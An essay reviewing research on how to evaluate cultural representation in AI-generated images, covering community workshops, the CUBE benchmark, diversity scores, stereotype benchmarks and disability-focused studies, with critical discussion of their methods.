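People can easily mistake an ideal for a description. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a study of everyday life in Muncie, Indiana, that Robert and Helen Lynd published in 1929. The Lynds wrote that they had looked for a city as representative as possible of American life. They also wrote that Muncie's small Black and foreign-born population was unusual for an industrial city, which they considered an advantage, and they saw no contradiction. Muncie's Black population was growing, but the Lynds excluded it from their results. One table reports how many schoolchildren agreed that the white race was the best on earth, with a note that it omits the answers of Black pupils. The book became a bestseller, and newspapers treated it as a portrait of the nation. Following the historian Sarah Igo, Chasalow and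 Levy describe the book's typical America as one the Lynds wished for.

An evaluator who asks for "a typical Pakistani family" could repeat the Lynds' mistake without noticing. It is fine to measure pictures against an ideal, provided that the evaluator says so. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, does this by measuring *preferred representation*, the way a community wishes to appear in visual media. A Kenyan organization of people with vision impairments wants braille displays to be drawn correctly, but it also wants pictures to show blind students getting an education and going on to careers, because many people in Kenya assume that educating them is pointless when jobs are so scarce. A picture of a blind lawyer could therefore deserve a high score even if it is atypical.

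A case in Chasalow and Levy's history helps to justify such a choice. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and defended this with mortality figures. Their opponents replied that the figures came from the era of slavery and could change, and that equal treatment was a matter of right regardless of the figures. Even an accurate record of how people have lived doesn't settle how an institution ought to treat them or how a picture ought to show them.

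Chasalow and Levy suggest using "representative" sparingly, since it "can rarely stand alone", and stating in what way, to what extent and for whom something is representative.

### A bigger map

In *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, Qadri, Madaio and Gray argue against the hope that a dataset could make the choice unnecessary by growing large enough to contain every kind of wedding and school. They compare cultural datasets to maps, which are useful to people who know how they simplify. The Mercator projection served navigators well, but it distorts the relative sizes of the continents, and colonial powers later drew borders on such maps straight through existing communities.

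Reducing social life to a set of labels can erase meanings and distinctions that matter to the people being labeled. Classifiers trained on lists of offensive terms have flagged "queer" as hate speech even when used by people who had reclaimed it. Social media platforms have censored the Arabic word "shaheed", or martyr, although Arabic speakers also use it for people who died of an illness. The novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie has written that she had no need to think of herself as Black in Nigeria, where she was Igbo and Roman Catholic. Applying an American racial category to pictures of Nigerians would miss the distinctions that mattered to her there.

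Adding categories doesn't remove the problem, because whoever draws them up does so at a particular time and from a particular point of view. If most of the available photographs of a city are by tourists, collecting more of them will repeat the tourists' view. Qadri, Madaio and Gray propose that annotators discuss contested labels and that dataset builders record who took and labelled each picture. They also suggest storing several interpretations of one object. For example, an Akan drum from West Africa can be an object of trauma in the history of the slave trade and an ordinary part of social life for Akan people today.

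The paper is an opinion piece and contains no test of whether datasets built this way lead to better pictures. Its comparison with maps can also be used to argue for factual correctness, since someone looking for the post office can reasonably expect the map to put it on the correct street.

### Thirty-seven people and their own prompts

In their study of thick evaluation, Qadri and colleagues left "good" and "representation" undefined and observed how participants interpreted them. They selected 15 people each in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. All 15 took part in India, as did 11 in each of the other two countries. Research partners in each country handled recruitment and sought participants who differed in ways that matter locally. For example, Hindus are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India.

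Before the workshops, each participant wrote prompts about subjects they knew, combining an identity with a landmark or event from their own region, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher ran the prompts through an image generator and sent each participant the images from their own prompts. Working alone, participants then commented on whether each image was a good representation of their cultural experience.

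The workshops lasted about four hours. Those in Pakistan and Sri Lanka were held in person, and the two for India were held online. Participants discussed what they wanted from pictures of their culture, refined prompts with a model, and compared what they had seen. The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis on the transcripts and written comments. In this method, analysts label passages, group the labels into themes and treat their own interpretation as part of the method. All four researchers took part in the analysis and settled their differences in discussion.

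This procedure works well for finding criteria that nobody had thought to put on a form. It can't show how common each criterion is, and the paper gives quotations without counts. According to the paper's appendix, 30 of the 37 participants were under 35, and all but six had at least an undergraduate education. Older people in villages might have noticed other things.

### Five ways a picture can fail

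**Incorrectness.** Participants tried to generate images of the Lotus Tower in Colombo, the tallest structure in Sri Lanka, but could not get one with the right shape. Judging this requires knowing what the tower looks like, which Qadri and colleagues describe as little more than pattern recognition. Even someone from outside Sri Lanka could do it by comparing the image with a photograph.

**Missingness.** Another Sri Lankan participant noticed that the images never showed the post offices, the railway stations or the food. She said there were no beaches either, although "we are an island". A fellow participant said the Naa tree and the Bo tree were missing. To judge missingness, someone has to know what people would expect to see and which of those things make the place recognizable. A reference photograph can't supply this knowledge, since most photographs of Sri Lanka don't show a post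 office. Somebody who knows the country could write a list, which anyone could then use to check the images. The check has to cover the whole collection, because a single picture of a market isn't at fault for lacking a beach, and a test that scores one picture at a time can't detect that beaches are missing throughout.

Judging whether an image is specific enough to a culture takes fine-grained knowledge, which people from the same country may lack. An Indian participant recognized the saris in some pictures as a northern style, which she called more mainstream, and said a Marathi sari would look a little different. A Pakistani participant thought the long dresses and hijabs in another picture looked more Arab than Pakistani. When Kiden and colleagues had Swiss evaluators rate the coherence of an image of a supposedly Swiss person in lederhosen, two French speakers gave it 5 and 4 out of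 5, but the one German speaker recognized the costume as Bavarian and gave it 1.

Yet these are factual questions, and a reference could often settle them. A costume museum could confirm that the lederhosen are Bavarian, and a catalogue of saris labelled by region could show where the drape comes from. The evaluator needs a reference with fine enough categories, and an insider to point out that "Indian" or "Swiss" is too broad a label.

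An image lacks **coherence** when its parts don't belong together, even if each part is correct. A picture meant to show the Sinhalese new year combined Tamil clothes with lanterns that looked Chinese, and contained no symbol of the festival. A Pakistani woman objected that women pictured wearing jewellery at the Press Club looked as if they had come for a picnic, when in her experience women go there to protest.

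Coherence depends on norms that people seldom state because everyone around them already follows them. An evaluator can use references to identify the lanterns and the clothes individually, and can sometimes check how common a combination is, for example by counting the necklaces in photographs of protests. A survey could similarly test an Indian participant's claim that no woman covers her head in Punjabi villages any more. But counting can only show that behaviour is rare, not that it is improper.

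**Connotation.** In one set of pictures, every Pakistani man had a beard. A participant from South Punjab said that many Pakistanis have none, including a man in the workshop, and that his own was very small. He and others linked the beards to Western stereotypes of Pakistan. When he saw pictures with no women, he wondered what "they" must think of "us", as though Pakistanis lived two hundred years ago.

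One could check part of this by counting how many men in Lahore have beards and comparing that with the images. Judging the rest requires knowing how outsiders have portrayed Pakistanis before, and caring about it. A photograph of a real bearded man would not answer the participant, who never denied that such men exist.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

From the first of the five dimensions to the last, judges rely less on knowing what things look like and more on knowing how people behave and what others say about them. Participants often had this knowledge but couldn't explain it. When asked why a picture was wrong, several could say only that there was a "vibe" or an "energy". Qadri and colleagues infer that such knowledge can't always go into a rubric.

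Participants also distrusted outsiders' judgment, since outsiders might mistake a stereotype for an accurate portrayal, and they doubted their own judgment of other cultures for the same reason. The man who had objected to the beards said he would bring his own bias to pictures of Africa. Knowledge also varied among people from the same country. When the Pakistani group discussed the holiday of Nauroz, a man from Gilgit-Baltistan described ten days of celebration with contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. A woman from Gilgit knew it as a time for music and sport, and a third participant had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. A rater recruited only for being Pakistani might therefore have marked a correct picture of the egg contest as wrong.

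The remarks about vibes may also reflect participants' knowledge that the images were AI-generated. In one of Kiden and colleagues' workshops, a woman from Switzerland called the generated pictures "kind of off" and unsettling, but wondered whether she was biased because she knew a machine had made them. Qadri's participants also knew this. If the researchers had mixed in real photographs without identifying them, they could have separated the sense that a culture was depicted wrongly from the sense of looking at something synthetic.

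### Whether a thick construct needs a thick method

Qadri and colleagues base their case for thick evaluation on these findings. People who know a culture judge pictures of it by more than factual correctness, using social knowledge that is hard to spell out. A fixed scale or benchmark will therefore miss much of what they see, so evaluators also need discussion and open interpretation.

The workshops support the opening claim about as well as a sample of 37 people can. Participants complained about lanterns, jewellery and beards without being told to look for them, and a test confined to landmarks would have recorded none of these complaints. The setting did encourage them, however, because people who discuss representation for four hours will probably comment on more than whether a landmark is accurate.

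The claim that a fixed scale would miss the participants' judgements is an assumption, because the study had no second group of similar people who rated the same pictures on a form. Unlike in ordinary crowdsourced rating, the judges all came from the cultures shown, could raise anything they liked, and answered in conversation. The conversation may have made the difference, but asking the right people a better question may have been enough. One Sri Lankan participant listed the mismatched clothes in a family scene, then added that he had given it two out of five. The score recorded his verdict, but nobody could have learned from it that the scene included a boy in a sari.

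Kiden and colleagues come closer to a test because they use a simple form to ask about connotation. Evaluators from eight countries, in groups of about three, rated 312 pictures of their own cultures. They scored coherence from 1 to 5, answered yes or no on whether each picture was stereotyped and whether it was demeaning, and then discussed the pictures. The two yes-or-no questions were enough to register a large difference in connotation. The Swiss evaluators found all of their pictures stereotyped and none demeaning, while the Ugandan evaluators found 60% of theirs demeaning.

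In the discussion, the Swiss explained that Switzerland promotes much the same idealized picture of itself to tourists. The Ugandans had seen rural poverty even in pictures of the capital, Kampala, and feared that such images would keep tourists away.

The form worked less well in the Irish group. Its members gave fairly positive emotional ratings to pictures of families, then complained in discussion about how many of those families had alcoholic drinks. They had laughed at the pictures, which may explain the ratings. Each group had so few people that these cases only illustrate what a form can and can't detect, and the Irish case may only show that questions about emotion are a poor way to find out whether people feel insulted.

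*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* separates the definition from the scoring more completely. Each of three disability organizations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, worked out how its members wished to appear and expressed this in a library of 400 real photographs with descriptions. The scoring was much less detailed than this definition. One person, chosen to lead for the community, gave each generated picture a single number from 1 to 5. The researchers settled on one overall rating because the leads found it hard to compare two pictures that failed in different ways and could not consistently separate representation from image quality.

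They then trained a program for each community to predict its lead's ratings. On new pictures, the programs' rankings correlated with the leads' at 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Without this training, the same model's correlations were about zero for all three communities. The ratings must therefore carry some pattern particular to each community, which suggests that a number can capture part of a thick judgement. But the correlations are modest, and the one lead who rated pictures a second time agreed only moderately with the earlier ratings. We also can't tell from a rating of 2 whether the lead disliked what the picture implied or just how the hands were drawn.

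This evidence suggests that discussion is worth the time mainly when people are deciding what to measure and when somebody has to explain a score. A form may be enough for the scoring itself, if the people filling it in know the culture and helped shape the questions. Qadri and colleagues would probably object to limiting discussion in this way, since they think dialogue changes the judgements themselves, as participants' arguments with one another sometimes did. They concede that thick evaluation takes time and scales badly.

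Qadri and colleagues don't claim that the five dimensions hold outside their South Asian workshops, though they hope researchers elsewhere will find some of them transferable. They also present their matching of dimensions to methods as a hypothesis for others to test. The matches below follow theirs for incorrectness and connotation, but rely more on references and counts for the three dimensions in between, for the reasons given under each.

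| Dimension | Question for the judge | Fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does the named thing look like the real one? | Comparison with photographs, by anyone or by a program |
| Missingness | What would people who know the place expect to find in these pictures, and not find? | A list drawn up by those people, checked against a whole set of pictures |
| Specificity | Does this detail belong to the group named, or to a neighbouring one? | References labelled by region or subgroup, with a member of the group to say which labels matter |
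| Coherence | Would these people, things and actions go together? | Judgement by insiders who give their reasons, and a survey where they differ over how common something is |
| Connotation | What does the picture suggest about the people shown, and do they accept it? | Open discussion among those people, with ratings afterwards if a score is needed |

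## Testing factual correctness, and what the test leaves out

Anyone with a photograph of the Lotus Tower can check a generated picture of it, so incorrectness is the easiest of the five failures to test on a large scale. Researchers still have to decide which objects to check, where to find a list of them, and who will compare the pictures with the real thing. In *Beyond Aesthetics*, Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) documented nearly all of these decisions for CUBE, their benchmark of what they call cultural competence. They divided cultural competence into *cultural awareness*, a model's ability to portray a culture's objects accurately, and *cultural diversity*, its ability to avoid showing the same few objects when the prompt leaves the choice open.

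### From a database to a thousand prompts

Kannen and colleagues used countries to stand for cultures because they wanted to compare how well models serve people around the world. They chose Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States, partly for their populations and partly because their contractor could supply raters there. Grouping by country means that a Marathi sari and a northern one are both labelled Indian, and that a people who live on both sides of a border are not represented as one group.

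They then limited the test to single real objects that are easy to see and that people commonly associate with one country. The test covered cuisine, landmarks and art, a category that includes clothing, performance and styles of painting. They left out anything invisible, such as an accent, and anything with many parts, such as a complex scene or a relationship between objects. The test therefore could not have included a scene such as the women wearing jewellery at the Press Club.

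To find the objects, they searched Wikidata, a public database whose entries are connected by labelled links. The search worked as follows:

1. Start from general entries chosen by hand, such as "dish", "castle" or "folk art".
2. Find every entry connected to these by an "instance of" or "subclass of" link.
3. If an entry has a recorded country or country of origin, keep it as a cultural artifact.
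4. If it has neither, use it as a new starting point, and repeat for up to four rounds.

Biryani is an instance of "dish" with India recorded as its country, so the search keeps it. Bread has no country of origin, so the search moves on to its varieties and finds filone, an Italian loaf. This rule favours things that set a country apart, so the resulting picture of Italy is much like the one in the Panzani advertisement. Ordinary things that many countries share, such as a primary school classroom, never become prompts.

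The search returned about 500,000 entries, many of them wrong. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, check whether each item belonged to the country's cuisine, landmarks or art, and then suggest popular items that were missing. About 300,000 remained. A dish missing from Wikidata could enter the list only if the language model suggested it.

To test awareness, the researchers cut this list down to about 1,000 well-known artifacts. They estimated each artifact's popularity from the number of Google results for a user in its country. Common words in a name inflated some counts, so Japan Monkey Park had 75.9 million results and Turkey's Van Museum 35.5 million. Annotators from each country removed such cases. Even with accurate counts, this method favours things that people write about online, which may not be what matters most to them. Just over half of the final prompts are about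 food.

Each prompt placed one artifact in a fixed sentence, such as "A panoramic view of [place] in [country]." This lets researchers tell which object a model got wrong, but not how it handles several together. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) identifies the restriction to one culture per picture as a gap and presents a benchmark of scenes that mix people and landmarks from different cultures.

### What the raters answered

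Three trained raters from the relevant country judged each picture. They first said whether it was culturally relevant (yes, no or maybe). Then they rated its faithfulness (how well it matched the item described) and its realism from 1 to 5.

The paper words the first question in two ways. In the main text, raters decide whether the item belongs to their country. In the detailed guidelines, they decide whether the image shows something one might see there. An American rater could answer no to the first and yes to the second for the same plate of sushi, so a picture could pass fairly easily if raters followed the guidelines.

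Kannen and colleagues tested Imagen 2, a Google model, and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). These are the average faithfulness scores, with Imagen 2 first in each pair.

| Country | Cuisine | Landmarks | Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.8 / 2.1 | 3.6 / 2.7 | 3.5 / 3.2 |
| Japan | 2.4 / 1.8 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 2.8 / 2.0 |
| Italy | 2.6 / 2.2 | 2.6 / 2.2 | 4.2 / 3.0 |
| United States | 3.4 / 3.7 | 3.8 / 3.3 | 3.3 / 3.9 |
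| Brazil | 1.9 / 1.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.9 / 2.2 |
| France | 3.1 / 2.8 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 3.7 / 3.2 |
| Turkey | 2.2 / 1.8 | 3.6 / 3.0 | 2.5 / 2.1 |
| Nigeria | 2.7 / 2.1 | 2.4 / 1.9 | 2.1 / 2.0 |

Both models did badly, even though the researchers had chosen well-known artifacts. Brazilian raters considered 94.3% of Imagen 2's pictures culturally relevant, but gave its Brazilian dishes an average of only 1.9 for faithfulness. Apparently the model could produce food that looked Brazilian but wasn't the dish requested.

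Kannen and colleagues conclude that the models did worse on the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The scores for Brazil and Nigeria fit that conclusion, but Japan scored about as low as either, and India did better than Italy. Differences between raters may explain part of this. Japanese raters gave Imagen 2's images of food an average of 2.0 for realism, while Indian raters gave its images of Indian food 4.2. One Japanese rater objected that the fish in a picture of sushi looked like glossy plastic. The researchers acknowledge that standards of realism may differ between cultures, which makes it hard to compare countries. Comparing two models within one country is safer, because the same pool of raters judged both.

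The raters also disagreed a good deal about faithfulness. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.58 in India, 0.21 in Nigeria and 0.09 in France. A narrow factual question evidently doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Some raters may not have known the dish, or may have known a different version.

### How newer models do

Imagen 2 and SDXL are now old models, and researchers have mostly tested their successors in other ways. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic test based on an explicit definition of a fact as something that can be objectively verified from visual evidence, with the help of reliable sources if necessary. By this definition, a picture of the Statue of Liberty in 1890 should show it copper-brown, because its green coating had not yet formed. A picture of a water molecule should show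 two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but the oxygen need not be red, because that is only a drawing convention.

A language model proposes the facts that a prompt implies. Other models check these facts against a reference photograph, turn them into questions and answer the questions for each generated image. On 30 cultural prompts, the open models FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-dev scored 60 and 83 out of 100, and Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 87. Newer models are clearly better at this sort of task, though some of the prompts were about standardized objects, such as a German pedestrian crossing sign, which are easier to verify than a regional costume.

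The researchers checked the test by having it score real photographs too. A photograph should score at least as high as the generated picture for the same prompt, and on the cultural prompts it did so 97% of the time. But because the test uses a list of checkable facts, it favours pictures with visible labels. For Alexanderplatz station, the photograph scored 0.75 and the generated picture 1.00 because the station's name was not visible in the photograph.

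Scores depend heavily on what the checklist includes. WorldGenBench, another benchmark, has a checklist for each prompt, with details such as local architecture, vegetation, livestock and culturally appropriate clothing. *ToolArtist* (2026) reports that Nano Banana Pro scored only about 29 on it. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) also reports that Nano Banana Pro got fine details of real things wrong, and attributes this to the model's inability to search for photographs. The model's pictures improved when a separate program found references for it.

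References also improved pictures of Vietnamese concepts. Thai, Khong and Le (2026), in *SAVIER*, wrote 50 prompts that named these concepts without describing them. They requested "a Cham tower", for example, without mentioning its red bricks, which would have given the answer away. Each concept had a list of required visual features checked by a person. Pictures by FLUX.1-dev contained 45% of these features, weighted by importance. Adding written cultural descriptions to the prompts raised this to 59%, and adding a reference photograph as well raised it to 65%.

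The descriptions did not change the automatic score for how Vietnamese the pictures looked, which averaged 2.5 out of 5 before and after. CUBE's Brazilian dishes, by contrast, looked Brazilian but lacked the right features. Researchers therefore need to measure cultural appearance and correct features separately, even in a purely factual test.

### Counting different things

For the second half of CUBE, cultural diversity, Kannen and colleagues used open prompts such as "Image of tourist landmarks" and looked at the pictures in sets of eight. Programs matched each picture to the closest artifact on the list and recorded its country and continent. The researchers then calculated a quality-weighted Vendi score:

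score = average quality × (Vendi score ÷ number of pictures)

The Vendi score is the effective number of different things in a set. In its original form it is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the pictures, divided by the number of pictures. In CUBE's simplest versions, two pictures have a similarity of 1 if they share a label and 0 if they don't. Each λ above zero is then just the share of the pictures that have a particular label.

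Suppose a model produces two pictures of the Eiffel Tower, one of the Palace of Versailles and one of the Colosseum. Their average quality is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If we group the pictures by artifact, the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the Vendi score is exp(½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ¼ ln 4), or 2.83. It's below 3 because the Eiffel Tower appears twice.

| Pictures count as the same if they share | Shares | Vendi score | Divided by 4 | Times quality |
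|---|---|---|---|---|
| An artifact | ½, ¼, ¼ | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| A country | ¾, ¼ | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| A continent | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The same four pictures can seem fairly varied or completely uniform, depending on how they are labelled. None of the versions measures variety among pictures with the same label, so four pictures of the Eiffel Tower (in snow, during a protest, at a wedding and on a tea towel) would get the lowest possible Vendi score. A badly drawn tower still counts as a tower if the programs match it to the right entry. When people checked a small sample, about 70% of the matches were correct.

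Multiplying by quality also makes the results harder to interpret. The highest score in CUBE, for the variety of dishes in Imagen 2's pictures of food, was 0.24. Before the multiplication it was 0.91, equivalent to about seven different dishes in eight pictures. The final score is low mainly because the pictures' average quality was 0.27, as estimated by a program trained on people's preferences between images. Kannen and colleagues conclude from such low scores that models fall short of the world's cultural breadth. The scores for variety of continents are better evidence for this, because the same pictures scored only 0.32 even before the multiplication, equivalent to two and a half continents.

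People also need to know which kind of diversity they are judging. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* reports an experiment in which experts compared sets of four pictures. They chose the expected answer 30% of the time when nobody specified what should vary, and 82.5% of the time when the instructions named the attribute, such as the material of a chair. The researchers also tested Vendi scores based on numerical descriptions of the pictures' appearance, and the best version agreed with human judgements about 65% of the time.

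### How far the charge of narrowness holds

The review by Kiden and colleagues indicates how often studies use the narrow tests that Qadri and colleagues criticize. Of the 27 studies in the review, ten used cuisine as a proxy for culture and eight used clothing, while two used emotions or values and only one used social and political relations.

The review also sorts the studies by method. Five used structured benchmarks, in which a program looks for cultural proxies in a large set of pictures. Fifteen, including CUBE, combined automatic methods with some human evaluation. Five analysed a small number of pictures in depth, without a benchmark. Only two were community-based, one of them by Qadri and colleagues. The review covers only research in English up to early 2025.

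Other surveys of the field found much the same. *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists benchmarks and the concepts they cover. Food, buildings and art recur, although one of the studies covers moral discipline, education and security. *Going PLACES* (2026) notes that researchers often take their artifacts from online knowledge bases. It calls their work crucial but says the reality is "much richer and more complex". It tests whether local participants write prompts with a wider range of artifacts.

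ViSAGe is the best-known counterexample, since it is a large benchmark about stereotypes. Rida Qadri, who led the work on thick evaluation, is one of its authors. Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, started from an existing collection of stereotypes about nationalities. They generated 15 pictures of a person from each of 135 groups with an early version of Stable Diffusion. Raters saw each picture with a mixture of attributes stereotypically linked to the group and random ones that were not, and ticked those they could see. The researchers then calculated, for each group,

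stereotypical tendency = average rate of stereotypical attributes ÷ average rate of random attributes

The stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear on average, and 27 times as likely for Nigerians. Raters ticked "poor" about half the times it was shown with a picture of a Bangladeshi. A similar test might well have flagged the cracked wall and bare feet in the classroom picture.

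ViSAGe also narrows its subject. The researchers kept only the 385 of 1,994 original attributes that all three annotators agreed could be shown in a picture, which included "sombrero" but not "intelligent". All the raters lived in the United States, though they identified with different nationalities, so the test measures what US residents recognize as a stereotype. The ratio also can't separate stereotypes from ordinary facts, since the list for Indians includes "brown". The offensiveness scores come from earlier ratings of the words, and nobody asked Bangladeshis how they felt about the pictures.

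*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) tests image models on the complex scenes that CUBE excluded. Its benchmark covers 576 social activities, such as greetings, meals and funerals, in 16 countries. Language models listed the details one might expect in each scene, including clothes, actions and how people are arranged. Pictures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image contained 40% of these details for countries in the Global North and 35% for those in the Global South. No picture could contain them all, because the lists include alternatives. For instance, an Iranian family might eat at a table or on the floor around a cloth called a sofreh.

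Malakouti and colleagues also measured exaggeration by checking whether generated pictures matched stereotypes more strongly than photographs found through Google. This measure comes closer to addressing the participants' objection about beards because it covers emphasis as well as accuracy. But if the photographs already exaggerate a stereotype, a generated picture can exaggerate it just as much without being counted as exaggerated.

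CUBE calls its own definition of culture narrow, notes that countries are seldom culturally uniform, and recommends complementing its work with community-based methods. It doesn't claim to measure what pictures mean to people. Critics are right that most of this research is narrow, but that doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. The name "cultural competence" is a more serious problem, because someone who sees only that a model scored high on it could reasonably expect more than correct dishes and buildings.

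### Why researchers narrow the test

*Fanar 2.0* (2026), a paper on the Arabic AI system Fanar, says the system's developers needed a cultural benchmark that would reliably detect small improvements, cost little, give quick results and show them what to fix. They had each model produce one image for each of 1,000 prompts under fixed settings, and used Google's Gemini to score the images with a rubric.

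Using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of a model's accuracy. If a model gets about half its prompts right, a test with 1,000 prompts estimates its true success rate to within about 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. With 50 prompts, the margin is about 14 points. A developer who has improved a model by 5 points could easily miss the improvement in the smaller test, and would be unlikely to detect it in a four-hour workshop.

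To compare models, everyone has to use the same prompts and criteria. A group discussion is hard to repeat, since another group may raise different subjects, and the same people may have changed their minds by the time the next model comes out. Testing single objects also makes faults easier to trace. When a picture of a Cham tower fails, the developer knows what to work on, whereas a picture of a whole festival could fail for many reasons. Jha and colleagues had a related motive. They wanted less subjective results, so they discarded attributes that annotators found doubtful.

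These are good reasons to run a narrow test, but its results still don't measure what it leaves out. Kiden and colleagues had planned to turn their list of cultural elements into a benchmark, but workshop participants, particularly those with expertise in cultural studies, warned them against creating a "universal test". The participants accepted that some things can be counted, such as historical facts and whether an item is present, but feared that relying too much on numbers would bias the assessment against what communities feel.

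### When a factual test is the right one

Kannen and colleagues justify their emphasis on realism by pointing to products that people use to learn about the world, such as search engines, online courses and travel planners. Someone who looks up a temple before visiting it needs a picture of that temple. But the researchers accept that realism may not matter when someone wants a false image, such as a photo of the Taj Mahal in a desert.

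A factual test works best when the prompt names a specific thing, good references exist, and people who know it mostly agree on what it looks like. The weaver's cloth meets these conditions if her community agrees on the five bands. Road signs and famous buildings also meet them. A dish with many household versions meets them less well, which may be one reason CUBE's raters disagreed. Developers can also use such a test to check that a new version of a model hasn't become worse at something the old one could do.

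Factual errors can matter a great deal to the people depicted. In workshops held by Kiden and colleagues, participants discussed pictures that showed chapati or Ethiopian injera instead of canjeero, a Somali flatbread. A Rohingya man from Myanmar said he had given precise descriptions to almost every AI platform, but the faces and objects he got were still very different from those of his people. He was asking for factual correctness, which a test could measure. But CUBE has no prompts about the Rohingya, because Myanmar is not among its eight countries.

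## Choosing the viewers and the questions put to them

If someone added prompts about the Rohingya to CUBE, its method would call for three raters from Myanmar, but a rater from Yangon might know no more about Rohingya food than a foreigner would. Even factual questions need raters who know the answer. Judgments about whether a picture insults the people in it depend even more on whom researchers ask and what they let the raters say.

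Researchers can choose from four main kinds of rater. Anonymous crowdworkers are cheap and quick to recruit, but may never have met anyone from the culture shown. Nationals know what most people in their country know, but may share the majority's mistakes about a minority. Members of a subculture can correct those mistakes, but they are harder to find and may know little about the rest of the country. Experts such as curators can date a garment or name a style of painting, but may know less about what people wear every day now.

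Crowdworkers can also be cultural insiders if researchers select them for it. In their paper on thick evaluation, Qadri and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Stable Diffusion by Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan as an example of both anonymous crowdwork and research whose evaluators came from the culture shown.

The form of the question matters too. A parent who dislikes the classroom picture might answer three common kinds of question like this:

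| Question | Her answer | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5, how well does the picture match the prompt? | 4 | It shows a classroom, with little missing |
| Does the picture contain a stereotype? | Yes | She objects to something |
| What, if anything, is wrong with it? | "It looks like a charity poster" | What she objects to |

Researchers can average scale ratings and count flags, but someone has to read and sort the comments. Qadri and colleagues object that raters usually have to fit what they see into categories researchers set in advance, so any other observation is lost or mistaken for a different problem.

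The choice of prompts also limits the findings, because viewers can judge only the images those prompts produce. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations* (2025), 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs wrote and edited their own prompts, using the terms they preferred.

### What insiders noticed

*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of what people see in AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. It used focus groups of 36 people, 15 from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. Most were academics or worked in museums and the arts. Each person attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country and commented on pictures from four or five prompts. The four models that made the pictures are now long out of date, so the study is more useful for showing who noticed what than how often models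 fail.

One prompt was about Heer Ranjha, a famous love story set in rural Punjab. The pictures left out Heer, the woman in the story, and showed only a man. A Pakistani participant described him as a stereotypical north Indian monarch, but Ranjha came from a farming family. Bangladeshi participants found Hindi text in pictures of Bangladeshi Language Day, which commemorates a campaign for the Bengali language. Participants from both countries complained that pictures of "South Asia" looked Indian. The Indian groups raised this much less.

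The Indian participants also differed in the problems they described. One academic, a Dalit (a member of the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy), pointed out that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but none of the community's songs or dances. When prompted for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, the model showed the family celebrating as upper-caste Hindus do. Only participants from an oppressed caste described such problems in depth. A study that recruited only upper-caste Indians might have recorded nothing about caste, and its results would not have shown that anything was missing.

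Participants thought outsiders would miss errors like these. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show it, because no outsiders judged the same pictures.

Research on disability comes closer to a test. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people found that models kept reducing each disability to a stock type, and identified 17 stereotypes. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the stereotypes that can appear in a single picture into four groups: pity, extreme imagery such as superheroes, scenes of medicine or death, and badly drawn or overemphasized equipment. It had to leave out the complaint that models show too many wheelchairs, because nobody can judge that from one picture.

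They then asked 103 people in the United States, about a third of them disabled, to imagine choosing pictures for a presentation about people with disabilities. Each participant saw ten pictures, eight of which contained a stereotype, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use each one. Participants evidently had a slight preference for the pictures without stereotypes, which averaged 4.77, compared with 4.08 for the stereotyped ones.

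Some of them then read a one-page lesson on the four stereotypes and rated the pictures again. Their willingness to use the stereotyped pictures fell by about 0.6 points, significantly more than among people who had not read the lesson. The lesson had no statistically significant effect on answers to a second question, about how well each picture represented the disabled person. A researcher who had asked only the second question might have concluded that the lesson had no effect.

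One picture showed a blind person wearing a blindfold, a common stereotype. Two disabled participants initially gave it the top score of 7, then lowered it to 1 once they learned this. At most one of them was blind or visually impaired, because the whole sample included only one such person. "Disabled" is a broad label, like "Indian", and a person with epilepsy may be an outsider when judging a picture of a blind person.

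Other participants recognized a stereotype but were still willing to use the picture because they wanted the person in it to "look" disabled. A page of instructions can teach outsiders to recognize stereotypes, but they may not object to them.

### A form for ten countries

*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from ten countries, too many to compare easily through discussions on this scale. Its form combined a rating scale, a flag and written comments. GPT-4o wrote short prompts based on entries about greetings, etiquette, family, religion and important dates in Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website. Three people from the relevant country checked each prompt, which was kept if at least two of them recognized the scene and thought it fitted their culture's values. This check excludes nonsense, but it can also exclude customs that only a minority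 would recognize.

That left 983 prompts. Four models each made one picture per prompt, except for 295 pictures that safety filters blocked. Imagen 3 blocked 290 of these, mostly because they involved children. Three raters judged each of the remaining 3,637 pictures, which gives 10,911 ratings.

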